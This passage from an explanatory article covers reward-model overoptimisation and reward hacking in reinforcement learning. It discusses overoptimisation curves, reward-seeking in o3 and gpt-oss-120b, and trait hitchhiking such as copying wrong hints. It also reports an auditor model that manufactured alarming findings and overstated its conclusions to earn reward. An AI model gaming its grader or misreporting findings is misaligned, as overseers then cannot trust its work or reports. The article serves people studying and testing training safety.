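To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far the agent had moved from where it started. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

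KL = average of ln(probability of the response now ÷ its probability at the start)

The average is over the optimised agent's own responses. If each of them is 20 times as likely as it used to be, KL is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-n, no measurement is necessary, because KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d is the square root of KL, and these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

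reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α is roughly how fast real quality improves at first, and β is how quickly exploitation reduces the gain. Both are fitted separately for each method. The reinforcement-learning curve probably doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where it is 0.8 standard deviations above the starting agent's average.

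| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

A designer with this curve would stop at about 150 responses. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so halving β can move the peak to a much larger d.

The curves can predict results that nobody has measured yet. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still fit. α and β also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so a team could use small reward models to estimate how much optimisation a larger one would withstand.

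A curve measures how much exploitation there is but doesn't identify the exploit, so someone still has to read the outputs. Because the curve is an average, a rare but disastrous exploit would hardly change it. If a gold model replaces people, the test also misses any bad response that both the reward model and the gold model score highly.

### Noise is only part of the problem

Some loss is unavoidable even if the agent finds no exploit. Suppose the proxy score is a response's true quality plus random error, and the two have equal variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects for favorable errors as much as for quality, so only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Gao and colleagues show that with normally distributed quality and random error, the real score would never fall as the proxy score rises. The real score did fall in their experiments, so the proxy must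 have had errors that the agents could exploit by producing unusual responses, or errors that weren't normally distributed.

Developers often try to prevent this by penalising the agent for moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

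### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods its designers had not tested, which train a model directly on people's preferences with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the trusted measure. The curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic curve in d, the formula Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, did about as well. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape.

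Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helps, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat a reward model as something that helps to pick the best of many responses, whose true quality varies with standard deviation σ, and prove that:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

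K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No method of training the reward model can beat this ceiling. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting agent no longer raises the ceiling. Only more data can, and increasing pM from 1,000 to a million raises it by just 38%.

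The proof assumes independent, normally distributed quality, which real responses don't have. But the researchers tested the general form of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A designer can therefore use the amount of preference data to set a rough limit on optimisation before training starts. The rule describes a gain that levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves rise and then fall, so it is a poor guide to how much harm too much optimisation does.

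### Workers who timed their income

Some simulations also train the agent that sets the rules. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) simulated a small economy in which workers of differing skill gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. A simulated government set income-tax rates for each tax period and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the workers to maximise their own well-being and the government to maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

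The workers learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which lowered their average tax. This works whenever the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on income up to 50 and 10% on anything above. A worker who earns 50 in each of two periods pays 40 in total, while one who earns 100 in the first and nothing in the second pays 25. Nobody had listed this strategy, and a simulation that treated each period separately would have missed it.

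Because the government learned alongside the workers, its tax rates could adapt to such behaviour. The learned policy had a higher top rate than the standard alternatives and gave larger net subsidies to people on low incomes. It did 16% better on the combined goal than a well-known formula from tax theory, even though workers were still gaming the system. Designers who can't remove an exploit may therefore be able to choose rules that work tolerably well despite it. But the policy was adapted to one set of learning workers, and a separately trained worker might do better against it.

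### What training selects for

A reward can also spread behaviour that it doesn't directly pay for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let w be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that can be read off the response itself:

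change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and s

Suppose 20% of a model's answers copy a hint from the user. A training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The covariance between copying and these multipliers is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so copying rises to 24%. This can happen even if the reward has no term for hints, as long as copying is more common in answers that score well.

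Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion on a separate test. Sums of the covariance closely matched the measured change.

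The equation explains a change more than it forecasts one, because calculating w requires the model from after the training step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts the forecast. It describes how much each batch of training strengthens a behaviour:

increase in log-weight = c × share of responses showing the behaviour × their average advantage

A behaviour's advantage is how far the rewards of responses that show it exceed those of other responses to the same prompt, and c is a constant of the training recipe. The result resembles replicator dynamics. Across 318 training runs, the developers compared gains predicted from the model before reinforcement learning with the gains that followed. A behaviour's starting frequency helped predict the gains, and adding its advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate.

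The formula's most important implication for testers is that a short test could miss a rare exploit that a full training run could make common. If two behaviours have the same advantage but one appears in 10% of responses and the other in 0.1%, training initially reinforces the rarer one a hundredth as strongly.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Comparing the reward with a trusted measure detects reward hacking, but a model can also work out what its grader rewards and behave well only to earn that reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and stresses that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. For example, a simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A coding model that considers faking its test results, but decides not to because a grader would probably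 notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

Højmark and colleagues designed the invented documents they used with o3 to reveal this second kind of motive. Besides the broken promises, the researchers tested harmless preferences in coding style, such as a grader that likes one kind of loop and users who like another. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as its training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, its choices changed comparatively little. This control suggests that the model was not simply becoming easier to influence. The documents also shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b towards the grader, by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in a version trained to hack rewards.

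One explanation is that working out what the grader rewards is useful in nearly every training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

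If 10,000 practice episodes are split evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in up to 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, the maximum falls to 10. A habit of guessing what the grader wants can earn rewards in all 10,000 episodes in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which a large enough variety of environments makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

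If the prediction is right, testers who check environments one at a time could miss the exploit, because the narrow trick is rare and the general strategy looks like good behaviour. They would need at least one run on the full mixture of environments.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same kind of documents on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It differs from o3 in too many ways to tell whether the amount of training, its variety or something else explains the different results, but the null result is a good reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers.

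### Flaws that only training exposed

The best measure of an audit of a reward scheme would be how many flaws it finds before training and how many appear only afterwards. In one case from Anthropic, the flaws appeared during training. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an attempt to teach Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Rosu and Wang first tried a reward based on how concerning the auditor's findings were. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward on models with a known hidden behaviour. The auditor exploited both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by presenting conclusions it had not established.

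The designers might have caught some of this before any training with a simple check: scoring a scripted auditor that raises the alarm about every model, including harmless ones. A high score would have shown that the scheme rewarded raising the alarm. However, scripts can only test exploits that someone has thought of. A short training run can find others, as it did with the long critiques in Kenton and colleagues' debates.

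Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This scheme was harder to exploit, but they still had to include harmless models to keep false accusations rare. In the best version, harmless models made up half of each batch. The small auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false accusations was 99.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, rising from 4.6 to 14.0 on the researchers' scale, although the reward did not target realism separately.

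### Do small agents predict large ones?

All these tests save money by using a smaller agent or a shorter run than real training would. The most direct evidence that a smaller agent can stand in for a larger one comes from Gao and colleagues, who optimised agents of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger agent gained less because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. In that experiment, designers could have used the smaller agent to decide when to stop training the larger one.

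A fivefold difference in size is modest, though, and the agents could only write single responses to prompts, not edit files or look for a grader's code. The 2024 study of direct training on preferences also found that less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. A designer who tested a reward with a small agent might therefore correct the reward's bias toward long answers but miss the subtler exploits that a better agent would use.

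Under Soubki and colleagues' equation, a trait that never appears in an agent's responses has zero covariance with anything, so this kind of selection can't make it more common. A test with a small agent will therefore miss any exploit that the agent can't carry out even by accident, however long the test runs.

The exploits a small agent finds can also be false alarms. For example, copying a hint that is right half the time is a good policy for a model that is bad at arithmetic. A stronger model could get more reward by doing the sum, so it might never learn to copy under the same reward.

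An early version of the real model is the same size as the final model but has not had the same training. A team that ran the broken-promise test only on the earlier o3 checkpoint would have badly underestimated how much the grader's preferences would matter by the end of training. A team therefore has to keep using the trusted measure throughout the full run and pause to repeat the tests on newer checkpoints.
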